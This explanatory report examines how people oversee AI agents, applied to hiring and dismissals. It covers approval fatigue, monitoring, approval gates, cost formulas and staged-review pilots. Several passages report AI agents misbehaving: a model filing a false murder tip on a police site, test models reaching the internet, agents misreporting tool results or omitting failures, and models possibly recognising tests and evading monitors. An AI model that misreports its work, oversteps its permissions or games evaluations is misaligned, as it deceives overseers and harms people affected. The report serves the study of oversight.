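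Most of the data on how people supervise fast-acting agents comes from programmers, who adopted agents earlier than other professions. A coding agent writes and changes software and runs commands. Like employers, programmers can choose human-in-the-loop oversight, where the agent asks them to approve these actions, or human-on-the-loop oversight, where it acts while they watch.

### Why an agent is harder to check than a score

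A recruiter who doubts a candidate's score can open the CV and judge for herself. Mitchell and colleagues argue that to check an agent, she would also have to follow its plan, the software tools it chose, the data it gave them and its exchanges with other agents. Some of this changes or disappears while the agent is working. Agents also sometimes misreport what a tool returned or leave a failure out of their account of the work.

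Errors carry forward, too. An agent that counts one year of experience instead of three will use the wrong figure when it ranks the payroll clerk, writes to her and gives her interview slot to someone else. Each later step looks correct given the one before it. Even if an agent gets 99% of its steps right and its errors are unrelated, it will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. A reviewer who checks a few of those steps will usually see nothing wrong.

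*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines cases where every step is allowed but the combination is not. The hospital's agent might have permission to read leave records, compare clerks' output and draft letters. By doing all three, it could propose dismissing Carla for having been on leave. The conventional approval screen in the paper's user study shows the reviewer neither the details of the action nor the steps that led to it, so a manager who sees only a request to draft a letter has no reason to refuse.

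The person using the agent also wants it to finish. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents turn their users into overseers, who are supposed to stop the work they asked for if it goes wrong. A recruiter with six vacancies to fill has a strong incentive to let the agent continue.

### In the loop: approval fatigue

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approve 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

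If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 93% of them, so the approval rate alone is not proof of inattention. Researchers also need to know which requests the user should have refused. They knew this in the experiment behind *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants who approved an agent's work step by step let through 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the agent's task, or 40%.

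That is only seven such actions per participant, so exhaustion is probably not the main reason people approve too much. Still, among the study's first 94 participants, those asked to approve the agent's actions blocked 25 percentage points more of this overreach than those who instead wrote rules for it in advance.

Many users avoid approval requests by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had allowed every action without being asked, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they show how approval fails but can't be used to estimate how often.

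Other coding agents, such as Copilot CLI and Codex, offer a middle course by letting users approve a single action or give permission for a whole session or longer, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes. A user who chooses the longer permission to avoid pop-ups moves from in the loop to on the loop, and is out of the loop if they then stop watching. Employers' screening tools can come to reject applicants automatically in much the same way.

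### On the loop: watching without following

People who let an agent run may not watch it very closely. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly. These developers rarely monitored an agent in real time, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. One had found that correcting an agent halfway through did not get it back on track, so the only reliable intervention was to stop it and start again. In recruiting, restarting an agent would not undo the emails it had already sent.

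Several developers relied on the agent's plan instead of watching it work. They trusted the plan to show what the agent would do, and judged the finished work partly by how good the plan looked. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." This saves a lot of time because a plan is much shorter than the code it leads to. But other developers in the study described agents that ignored instructions or forgot an important decision a few hours later. Luna also went weeks without following its own attendance policy, though the policy was sensible.

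Other shortcuts included taking passing tests as proof that code was correct, and one developer felt more confident when two different agents gave similar answers. The developers found code harder to understand when they had not written it, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as Dhanorkar and colleagues do. The participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks that finished quickly and needed little monitoring, so the study does not show that they would have failed to monitor longer ones.

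However, longer tasks are becoming more common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that half of Claude Code's stretches of work last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026.

### A false tip that took 72 days to find

On 18 July 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

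The model was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited filling in forms. Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. That may well be right, but the police still received a false statement that appeared to come from a witness.

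Anthropic discovered on 28 September that its AI model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder 72 days earlier, and it told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police had not known about the tip until then, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

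Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. In this case, that was because the police website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

Anthropic ended the automated test once it found the tip, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. It could have ended the test on any of the previous 72 days, but it didn't know there was a reason to.

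Other incidents follow the same pattern. When Anthropic reviewed records of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, it found signs that models had reached the internet and stopped all such tests the same day. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. OpenAI found one incident ten days after it happened and another after 22 days, according to Mediafax's Romanian news report *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. These companies build the models and employ specialists to study how they behave, so few employers will be better at noticing when an agent goes wrong.

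The number of people harmed grows with each day an employer takes to notice an agent's errors. Suppose an agent rejects 200 applicants a day and is wrong about one in fifty. A recruiter who notices the problem after one day has four people to write to. After 72 days she has 288, and although she has the same authority to reverse the rejections, most of the jobs have probably gone.

### Does using agents wear down the skills that oversight needs?

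In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the "ironies of automation". As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what it is doing. They are then least prepared when the machine fails and they have to take over.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who delegate work to agents stop looking for evidence and solving problems themselves. They lose skill and lose track of what the agent is doing, so they approve more of its work without checking. If developers then treat those approvals as signs of success and train new models on them, the models may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would make the next overseer's job even harder.

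The evidence for these steps varies a lot.

| Step in the argument | Data on people using agents | Support from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People approve without checking properly | Approval rates and the overreach experiment | Research on repeated alerts in medical software |
| People rely on shortcuts | Interviews with developers | Chatbot users who took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy |
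| People lose track of the work | Interviews and personal accounts | Older research on operators of automated systems |
| People lose skill | Mostly developers' own worries | Studies of other automation and of AI-assisted essay writing |
| Careless approvals make later models harder to oversee | None; a prediction | Research on chatbots that flatter their users |

The argument's first two steps are reasonably well supported, but its most important claim, that people lose skill, depends mainly on analogy. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on coding agents, 12 were concerned about losing their understanding of their own code, and 13 about subtle bugs getting through review. These are informed worries, not measurements of lost skill. A better test would have people review an agent's work containing known mistakes, before and after a year of using agents, and compare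 their results with those of people who had not used any.

The analogy with older automation is plausible, because a recruiter who never reads a full application gets no practice at reading one. But an operator who takes over a failing machine may have seconds to act, while a recruiter can usually take an hour. Some lost skills may also not matter. A programmer who forgets a command's exact wording can look it up, and may still judge a program's design well. The skill an employer needs to protect is the ability to recognise a suitable applicant or an unfair dismissal.

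Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a result for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

### Do experienced users intervene less often but better?

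Anthropic's data supports a more optimistic view. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw the agent by stepping in when something needed correcting, rather than by approving each action. It therefore argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

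Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people let it do more. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical about the same figures, observing that experienced users grant the agent much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. In relative terms, though, both figures roughly doubled. Experienced users still left about nine in ten stretches of the agent's work uninterrupted, and nobody knows how many of those contained a mistake.

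Interruptions also don't always catch mistakes. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Less approval doesn't necessarily mean more trust, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

Anthropic's own staff provide slightly better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Intervening less evidently did not make the results worse, but the models also improved over those months, so the figures do not show that the remaining interventions were better.

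People may also be less involved where mistakes are harder to spot. Among Anthropic's business customers, people were involved to some degree in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI that classified the records sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Claude Code partly compensates by stopping to ask questions, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps only if the agent detects uncertainty, and the hospital's agent treated the payroll clerk's one year of experience as certain.

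*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) makes the strongest case that experienced users can stay in control of agents. It observed 13 professional developers and surveyed 99, and found that they planned the work, supervised it actively and gave agents only a few tasks at a time. They also kept agents away from complex tasks and the most important parts of their software. Their control therefore depended partly on limiting what they delegated, an option an employer gives up when it buys an agent to handle 10,000 applications.

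### Software that watches the agent

Software can read far more than people can. Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' activity for cases like those in its cybersecurity tests, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports. At one minute per record, a person would have to read for more than 900 years without a break.

A search like this still finds problems only after they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that works in real time. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes most of the delay, at least for the kinds of problems the monitor was designed to detect.

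AI can also take over the approvals. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model reviews riskier actions in place of the user. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to approve a bad action. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, a person has to step in.

In Anthropic's tests, this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. The 17% can't be compared directly with the 40% that people let through in the overreach experiment, because the two tests used different actions. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them, and the set cannot include any that everybody missed. Anthropic considers the reviewer much better for people who would otherwise switch approvals off, but worse for those who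 check every action carefully. The company does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

AI monitors also have more general limits. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges models may recognise when they are being tested and may know more about how people monitor them than researchers believe. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave at work. A monitor may also share the agent's blind spots. If it raises too many alerts, the person who receives them will start to ignore them, which is another form of approval fatigue.

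In hiring, a monitor could easily notice that an agent had opened medical records or sent 212 emails instead of 12. A mistaken rejection is much harder to catch, because it looks like a correct one unless the monitor rechecks the evidence. Software should be better at spotting the unfair patterns that reviewers miss when they see one shortlist at a time.

### How much of this applies to hiring and firing?

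Anthropic warns that software is unusually easy to supervise. Programmers can run code to see if it works, compare it with the previous version and review it before release. A recruiter has no test that would show she rejected the best candidate, so mistakes in hiring should take longer to notice than mistakes in code.

Reversing an action is harder too. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its business customers' agent actions were irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as an example. An agent that sends rejections to job applicants routinely takes the same kind of action.

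The programmers in these studies were also unusually well qualified to supervise. Twenty of the 21 people surveyed for *Hedwig* had programmed for at least eight years, and *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, recruited only people with enough experience to judge an agent's output critically. A recruiter may know a lot about applicants but very little about how an agent ranked them.

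Her job is easier in other respects. She can understand a draft rejection better than most people can understand a computer command. An applicant can also usually wait until the next day for an answer, while a programmer who makes an agent wait that long loses most of the benefit of using it.

Of the two failures, approval fatigue probably applies more directly to mass rejections, because it depends on repetition rather than on anything specific to code. The manager in the ICO's case study who only glanced at applicants rated red behaved much like the users who accept 93% of requests. The percentages should not be applied to recruiters, because nobody has measured recruiters in the same way.

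A manager who approves two dismissals a year is less likely to approve one out of fatigue than to treat a well-written summary of the worker's record as the record itself. Developers make the same mistake with plans.

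## How can human approval be kept without slowing the work?

An employer can keep human approval and most of an agent's speed by choosing carefully which actions must wait for a person. The usual tool is an approval gate, a point in a workflow where the software stops until a named person approves, changes or refuses the next action.

How much an approval gate slows the work depends on which other steps have to wait for it. If the hospital holds its rejection emails until Friday, the hiring manager can interview the shortlisted candidates in the meantime, and only the rejected applicants wait longer. If it holds the interview invitations instead, the vacancy takes longer to fill.

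### An approval gate, step by step

Suppose the hospital's agent recommends dismissing Carla because she processed only 7,000 payslips in a year. With a gate, the dismissal goes through five steps:

1. The agent sends a request with the action it proposes, the facts behind it and its level of confidence.
2. A rule outside the agent classifies the request as allowed, forbidden or in need of approval.
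3. The software holds the dismissal and saves the request.
4. A named person, here the payroll manager, looks at the evidence and approves the request, refuses it or asks for more information.
5. The system carries out the decision and logs who made it, when, and what they saw.

Cheng and Cheng propose handling such requests through a separate service that all of an organisation's agents share. The hospital could then set its rules in one place instead of building them separately into its hiring and scheduling agents. For each request, the service determines whether a person has to step in, who that should be, what they may do and how to reach them. They describe a design but report no measurements, so nobody knows yet whether it would save time or improve decisions.

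The rule in step 2 belongs outside the agent because agents do not always follow their instructions, as when Luna lost track of its own attendance policy. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, recommends in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that approval be enforced through the system itself where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a separate software layer that returns "allow", "deny" or "approve" for each request, where "approve" suspends the action until a person has decided.

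Nobody can list every action in advance, so an approval gate needs a default for unlisted ones. The gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) first blocks forbidden actions, then lets harmless ones through, and sends everything else to a person. Anthropic's model could send its false murder tip because nobody had thought to forbid filling in forms. Under this rule, the form would have gone to a person unless somebody had expressly allowed it.

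The agent can keep working while a request waits for approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the software saves the held action in full and the agent carries on with other tasks until the decision arrives. If the payroll manager takes two days over Carla's case, the hospital's other work can continue.

The approver also needs good evidence. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the approver a review package that nobody can alter afterwards. This would have helped at Andon Labs, where Luna added another incident to the log after the company had approved the dismissal. Evidence should also be easy to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking it took less effort or the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. For Carla, that could mean showing her leave record beside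 her payslip count.

*Faramesh* (2026) proposes checking an action against the rules again after a person approves it and before it runs, in case something has changed. The log should also distinguish human approvals from automatic ones. Cheng and Cheng's service can approve some requests by itself, so an entry marked "approved" does not prove that a person reviewed the request.

### What if nobody answers?

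The payroll manager may be on holiday when an approval request arrives. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents, requires the agent's action to stay blocked until someone decides, and recommends refusing it once a deadline passes. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* instead applies whatever "safe default" the organisation has chosen.

The safest default when nobody responds to an approval request depends on the action. If nobody approves a dismissal, the employee should keep their job. If nobody approves next week's hospital rota, publishing none could leave a ward without staff, so repeating the last approved rota is probably safer. If nobody approves a rejection, the application should stay open, but somebody still has to deal with it, because an applicant who never hears back has in effect been rejected.

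Silence should not count as approval of a dismissal, because it does not show that anyone considered the case. If Carla loses her job when the deadline passes, the manager was only on the loop, with a veto the manager may not have known about. Waiting another day also costs the hospital only about $123 in pay, for which Carla will normally do a day's work, while a wrongful dismissal could cost her months of income.

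A manager could abuse this rule by ignoring a dismissal request she dislikes. The hospital can prevent that by sending it to a second named person after the deadline and recording who failed to answer.

Holding actions for approval does not help when they arrive faster than people can review them. A recruiter who spends two hours a day on approvals, at three minutes each, gets through 40. If the agent drafts 200 rejections a day, 800 will be waiting after a five-day week. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, beyond it, slowing the work, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. The employer then has to add staff or accept delays, instead of leaving the recruiter to read faster. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also treats human attention as limited, because approval fatigue makes the three-hundredth request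 less likely to get a careful reading than the fifth.

### When is a gate worth its cost?

Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an action needs human approval if its estimated chance of success is too low, it is irreversible, or it costs more than a set limit. This rule is easy to automate but works poorly for rejections. The hospital's agent was confident when it misjudged the payroll clerk, so a confidence threshold would not have caught the mistake. The *Guide* also counts sending an email as irreversible, so every rejection sent by email would need approval.

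A better rule compares what a gate prevents with what it costs. Prior review pays if:

**chance the AI is wrong × chance the reviewer catches it × harm avoided > cost of review + cost of delay + cost of wrong overrides**

A wrong override is a reviewer's mistake, such as refusing a justified dismissal. The figures in this table are guesses to show how the rule works, with the reviewer's time at $40 an hour.

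| Action | AI is wrong | Reviewer catches it | Harm avoided | Expected benefit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an interview by a day | 2% | 50% | $20 | $0.20 | $1 |
| Rejecting an applicant | 5% | 50% | $200 | $5 | $3 |
| Dismissing a payroll clerk | 5% | 50% | $16,000 | $400 | $300 |

Scheduling is too broad a category for a single approval rule. Moving an interview does not justify requiring human approval. But if a change to the rota would cost a nurse a $160 shift, reviewing it has a benefit of $1.60 at the same error and catch rates, which is more than the $1 the review costs.

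Whether human approval of rejections is worthwhile depends on whose harm counts. The $200 is a guess at the applicant's loss. The hospital loses much less, because it has plenty of other candidates. If it puts its own loss at $20, the benefit of review is only 50 cents, and it will not want to require approval. At these error and catch rates, review pays only if a wrongful rejection does more than $120 of harm. If tired reviewers catch one mistake in ten, that threshold rises to $600.

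For a dismissal, the harm from a mistake is six months of Carla's pay. The cost of the gate is two hours of the manager's time, one day's delay, and about $100 for the chance that the manager wrongly keeps someone on. The gate is worth its cost, but only if the manager examines the case properly. If she skims it and catches one mistake in ten, the benefit falls to $80, less than the cost of the delay alone.

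An estimate of the harm that human approval prevents should include only harm that nobody could correct later. Requiring approval is therefore worth more before a dismissal than before a change to an interview time.

An employer can measure some of these quantities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests slipping known mistakes into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the hospital adds ten faulty draft rejections and the recruiter stops four, her catch rate is 40%, though ten cases give only a rough estimate. The hospital also has to make sure these drafts never reach a real applicant.

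### When mistakes spread

The rule treats each action separately, but one unreviewed mistake can lead to others. Darapaneni and colleagues include this in a formula for the average cost per action:

**T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)**

Here *a* is the share of actions that the agent takes without review, *c* is the cost of reviewing one action, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* is how strongly mistakes spread. The first part of the formula is the cost of review and the second is the expected harm. If *β* is zero, the total is lowest when people review either everything or nothing. If mistakes spread, the best value of *a* can lie between 0 and 1, at (c − h) ÷ 2βh.

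Suppose reviewing an action costs $1, an unreviewed action does 30 cents of harm, and *β* is 1.5. The average cost is lowest, at 73 cents per action, when 78% of actions go unreviewed. Reviewing nothing costs 75 cents, so finding the exact share hardly matters. But if the harm is 80 cents, reviewing nothing costs $2, while reviewing everything costs $1, which is close to the minimum. An employer therefore gains much more from recognising which actions are harmful than from calculating the exact share to review.

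Darapaneni and colleagues note that nobody has estimated these quantities for a real agent. Their formula also overstates how useful review is because it assumes that review prevents all the harm, which the hiring experiments contradict.

Neither calculation accounts for a legal right to review. If the law entitles Carla to have a person check her dismissal, the hospital cannot refuse because the check would cost $410 and save only $400. Darapaneni and colleagues allow no autonomy for such decisions, whatever the cost. The calculations also leave out the value of having someone who can explain the decision and answer for it.

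### Checking a sample of 450 rejections

Rejections are the hardest case because there are so many. In the vacancy with 600 applicants, an AI tool rejected 450 before the hiring manager saw them. Reading all 450 at three minutes each would take 22.5 hours, while reading a random sample of 45 would take 2.25 hours.

If 5% of the rejections are wrong, the tool has wrongly rejected about 22 people. A sample of 45 rejections has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁴⁵), so sampling can reveal a faulty process. But it does not protect every applicant, because on average the sample includes only about two of the 22, and nobody reads the applications of the other 20.

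The 90% figure holds only if the recruiter recognises every mistake she reads. If she notices only half of them, her chance of finding at least one falls to about 68%. A small sample also gives a poor estimate of the error rate. If she finds two mistakes in 45, the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 15%.

Checking a sample helps applicants outside it only if the mistakes affecting them have the same cause as the mistakes found in the sample. Suppose both mistakes in the sample involve payroll staff whose job title was "finance assistant". The hospital can correct the agent's instructions and rerun all 450 applications, which might fix many of the other 20 mistakes. The recruiter should read the sample before the emails go out, while the results are still easy to correct.

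### Other ways to use the same hours

Appeals direct the recruiter's time to applicants who think the tool misjudged them. If 45 applicants appeal, including half of those wrongly rejected, she reviews far more mistakes than she would by spending the same time on a random sample.

| Design | Recruiter's time | Wrongly rejected people whose files she reads |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 450 applications before sending | 22.5 hours | About 22 |
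| Read a random 45 before sending | 2.25 hours | About 2 |
| Read 45 appeals after sending | 2.25 hours | About 11 |

The method in the last row depends on applicants knowing what to appeal against. Appeals also miss people who assume the employer was right, so a random sample of decisions is still worth reading too.

**Delayed execution** can let people appeal before a decision takes effect. The hospital could tell applicants that it intends to reject them, give the main reason, and wait three days for objections before closing their applications. If applicants aren't told, the delay does much less, because it helps only if a recruiter happens to look at the application in that time. A delay followed by automatic dismissal would not be good enough for Carla either.

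**Judging before seeing the AI's view** removes most of the time savings, because the recruiter has to assess each application from scratch. It makes more sense for the random 45. The hospital could mix them with applications the tool advanced, hide the tool's decisions, and compare those decisions with hers. Her agreement would then be better evidence that the tool was right, because she could not have copied it. It is still unknown whether judging first also makes reviewers better at resisting bad advice.

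People can also do some of their work before the agent makes any decisions. Bousetouane (2026), in *ProofAgent Harness*, calls this a "human on the bridge". Experts choose the goals, scoring rules and difficult test cases, and software then runs the tests on each new version of an agent. A payroll manager could contribute a CV that describes payroll work under another job title. An hour of her time might prevent the agent from overlooking such experience in hundreds of applications, without delaying any of them.

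Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, which makes the testing tool, and tried the tool on agents for customer support, medical triage, privacy and programming, but not hiring. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tests cannot cover every sequence of actions an agent might take, and that testing long sequences thoroughly is too expensive for most organisations. Expert tests are most useful for mistakes that people can predict.

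### Utah reduces review in stages

An employer could start by reviewing everything and review less as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this in medicine. Since 5 October 2026, it has let an app from Nolla Health prescribe acne creams and gels without a doctor writing the prescription. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages.

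| Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, in weekly reviews afterwards |
| After the 500th | At least 10% of prescriptions, in monthly checks |

To move on, Nolla must meet other conditions besides reaching the required number of patients. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's overview, physicians must agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions, and the AI must miss no "hard stops", meaning patients who do not qualify for the drug and need a physician immediately. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm and states that Utah does not endorse the technology.

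Tying autonomy to results is sensible, but 100 patients provide little evidence about rare mistakes. If ten of them have a condition that should trigger a hard stop, an AI that overlooks one such condition in ten has about a 35% chance of catching all ten. Agreement is also a weak measure if physicians approve prescriptions without examining them, because careless review would lead to more autonomy for the AI. Cheng and Cheng's design has the same weakness, because they suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may show which ones an organisation can automate.

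An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine before the AI handled that class alone. After about three months, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

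TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals too cautious. Doctronic would not have met Nolla's 95% standard, but it has a separate agreement with the state. These results show how the AI performs when physicians check its work, so they don't show whether later spot-checks would be enough.

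A hospital could copy the stages for its rejections, with three changes:

- **Count vacancies as well as applicants.** A single vacancy with 450 rejections would take the agent through the first stage and most of the second. Those 450 cases would reveal little about how it judges nurses, so each type of job should have its own count, much as Doctronic has one for each class of medicine.
- **Look for missing feedback.** A patient whose skin gets worse can tell Nolla. A wrongly rejected applicant usually disappears, so the hospital would need random checks and appeals to find out.
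- **Start again when the agent changes.** TechTarget quotes the health policy scholar Michelle Mello's warning about "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes after approval without the same scrutiny. A new model should return to full review.

Dismissals would hardly ever leave the first stage. A hospital that dismisses two people a year would need 50 years to reach 100 cases.

### Does approval slow adoption?

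*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that too much oversight reduces the efficiency gained from delegating work, and can make review worse when approval requests are frequent or rushed. Bousetouane considers reviewing everything by hand expensive, slow and inconsistent. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is supported by measurements of how much time approval takes in hiring.

The case for human approval is that people may not accept an agent without it. In one small example from Utah, the state's Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and in April 2026 it asked for the pilot to be suspended. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from it. Nolla met the board before receiving permission, and a physician the board chose now oversees the reviews. This suggests involving sceptics early can avoid a dispute later, although Nolla's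 acne creams are also easier to accept than many other drugs.

Legal safety can also speed adoption. An EU employer that keeps a person meaningfully involved does not need an Article 22 exception, and a Californian employer with a proper review is better prepared to defend a dismissal. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* draws on interviews with 18 practitioners to propose the hypothesis that oversight creates either danger or needless friction when it does not match an agent's authority. The researchers have not tested this.

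There is little independent evidence on time saved. The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed disagreed about it. Recruiters in the Philippine trial took longer to review an AI's interview than one of their own, but they did not have to conduct the AI's interviews. After three months, Utah's AI office had no robust evidence of benefits from Doctronic, partly because it had put safety first and scheduled most measurements of benefits for later.

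By a rough calculation, full approval of the 450 rejections cuts a recruiter's work from 37.5 hours to 22.5, if she needs five minutes to read an application from scratch and three to review a rejection drafted by the agent. Checking only the sample cuts it to 2.25 hours. Full approval therefore saves 40% of the original time, but costs the employer about $810 more per vacancy than checking the sample. Dismissals take far less time to review in total because there are so few, so the conflict between speed and approval is mostly about mass rejections.

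An employer could compare human approval of every decision with approval of only a sample by randomly assigning vacancies to each method, then measuring staff hours, days to fill the job and the number of mistakes found. Staff would then have to check the remaining decisions in the sampled group by hand to count the mistakes that sampling missed.

### Vendors' oversight schemes

Software vendors also advise customers on where to keep people involved. Workday divides decisions into three categories:

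- **Largely automated:** frequent tasks with little impact, clear rules and reversible mistakes.
- **Human in the loop:** the AI proposes and a person approves, especially where context matters.
- **Human in command:** a person makes the final decision and AI is only one input, for decisions with serious legal, financial, ethical or personal effects.

This is Workday's own advice, with no evidence that companies following it make better or faster decisions. Workday also reports that 87% of workers say AI makes them more confident in decisions when they trust the systems and data behind it. Because that figure is about trust in technology, it does not show that human approval speeds adoption.

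IMDA divides human involvement into four levels, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes and may audit the results. It also considers how reversible an action is, noting for example that an email to someone outside the organisation is harder to undo than a rescheduled meeting. Rejections are hard to place in Workday's scheme because they are frequent but neither low-impact nor easy to reverse.

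Workday says that AI may screen job candidates but should not reject them on its own. Workday's categories do not prevent this, because a customer could call its process "human in command" even if a person makes only the final choice.
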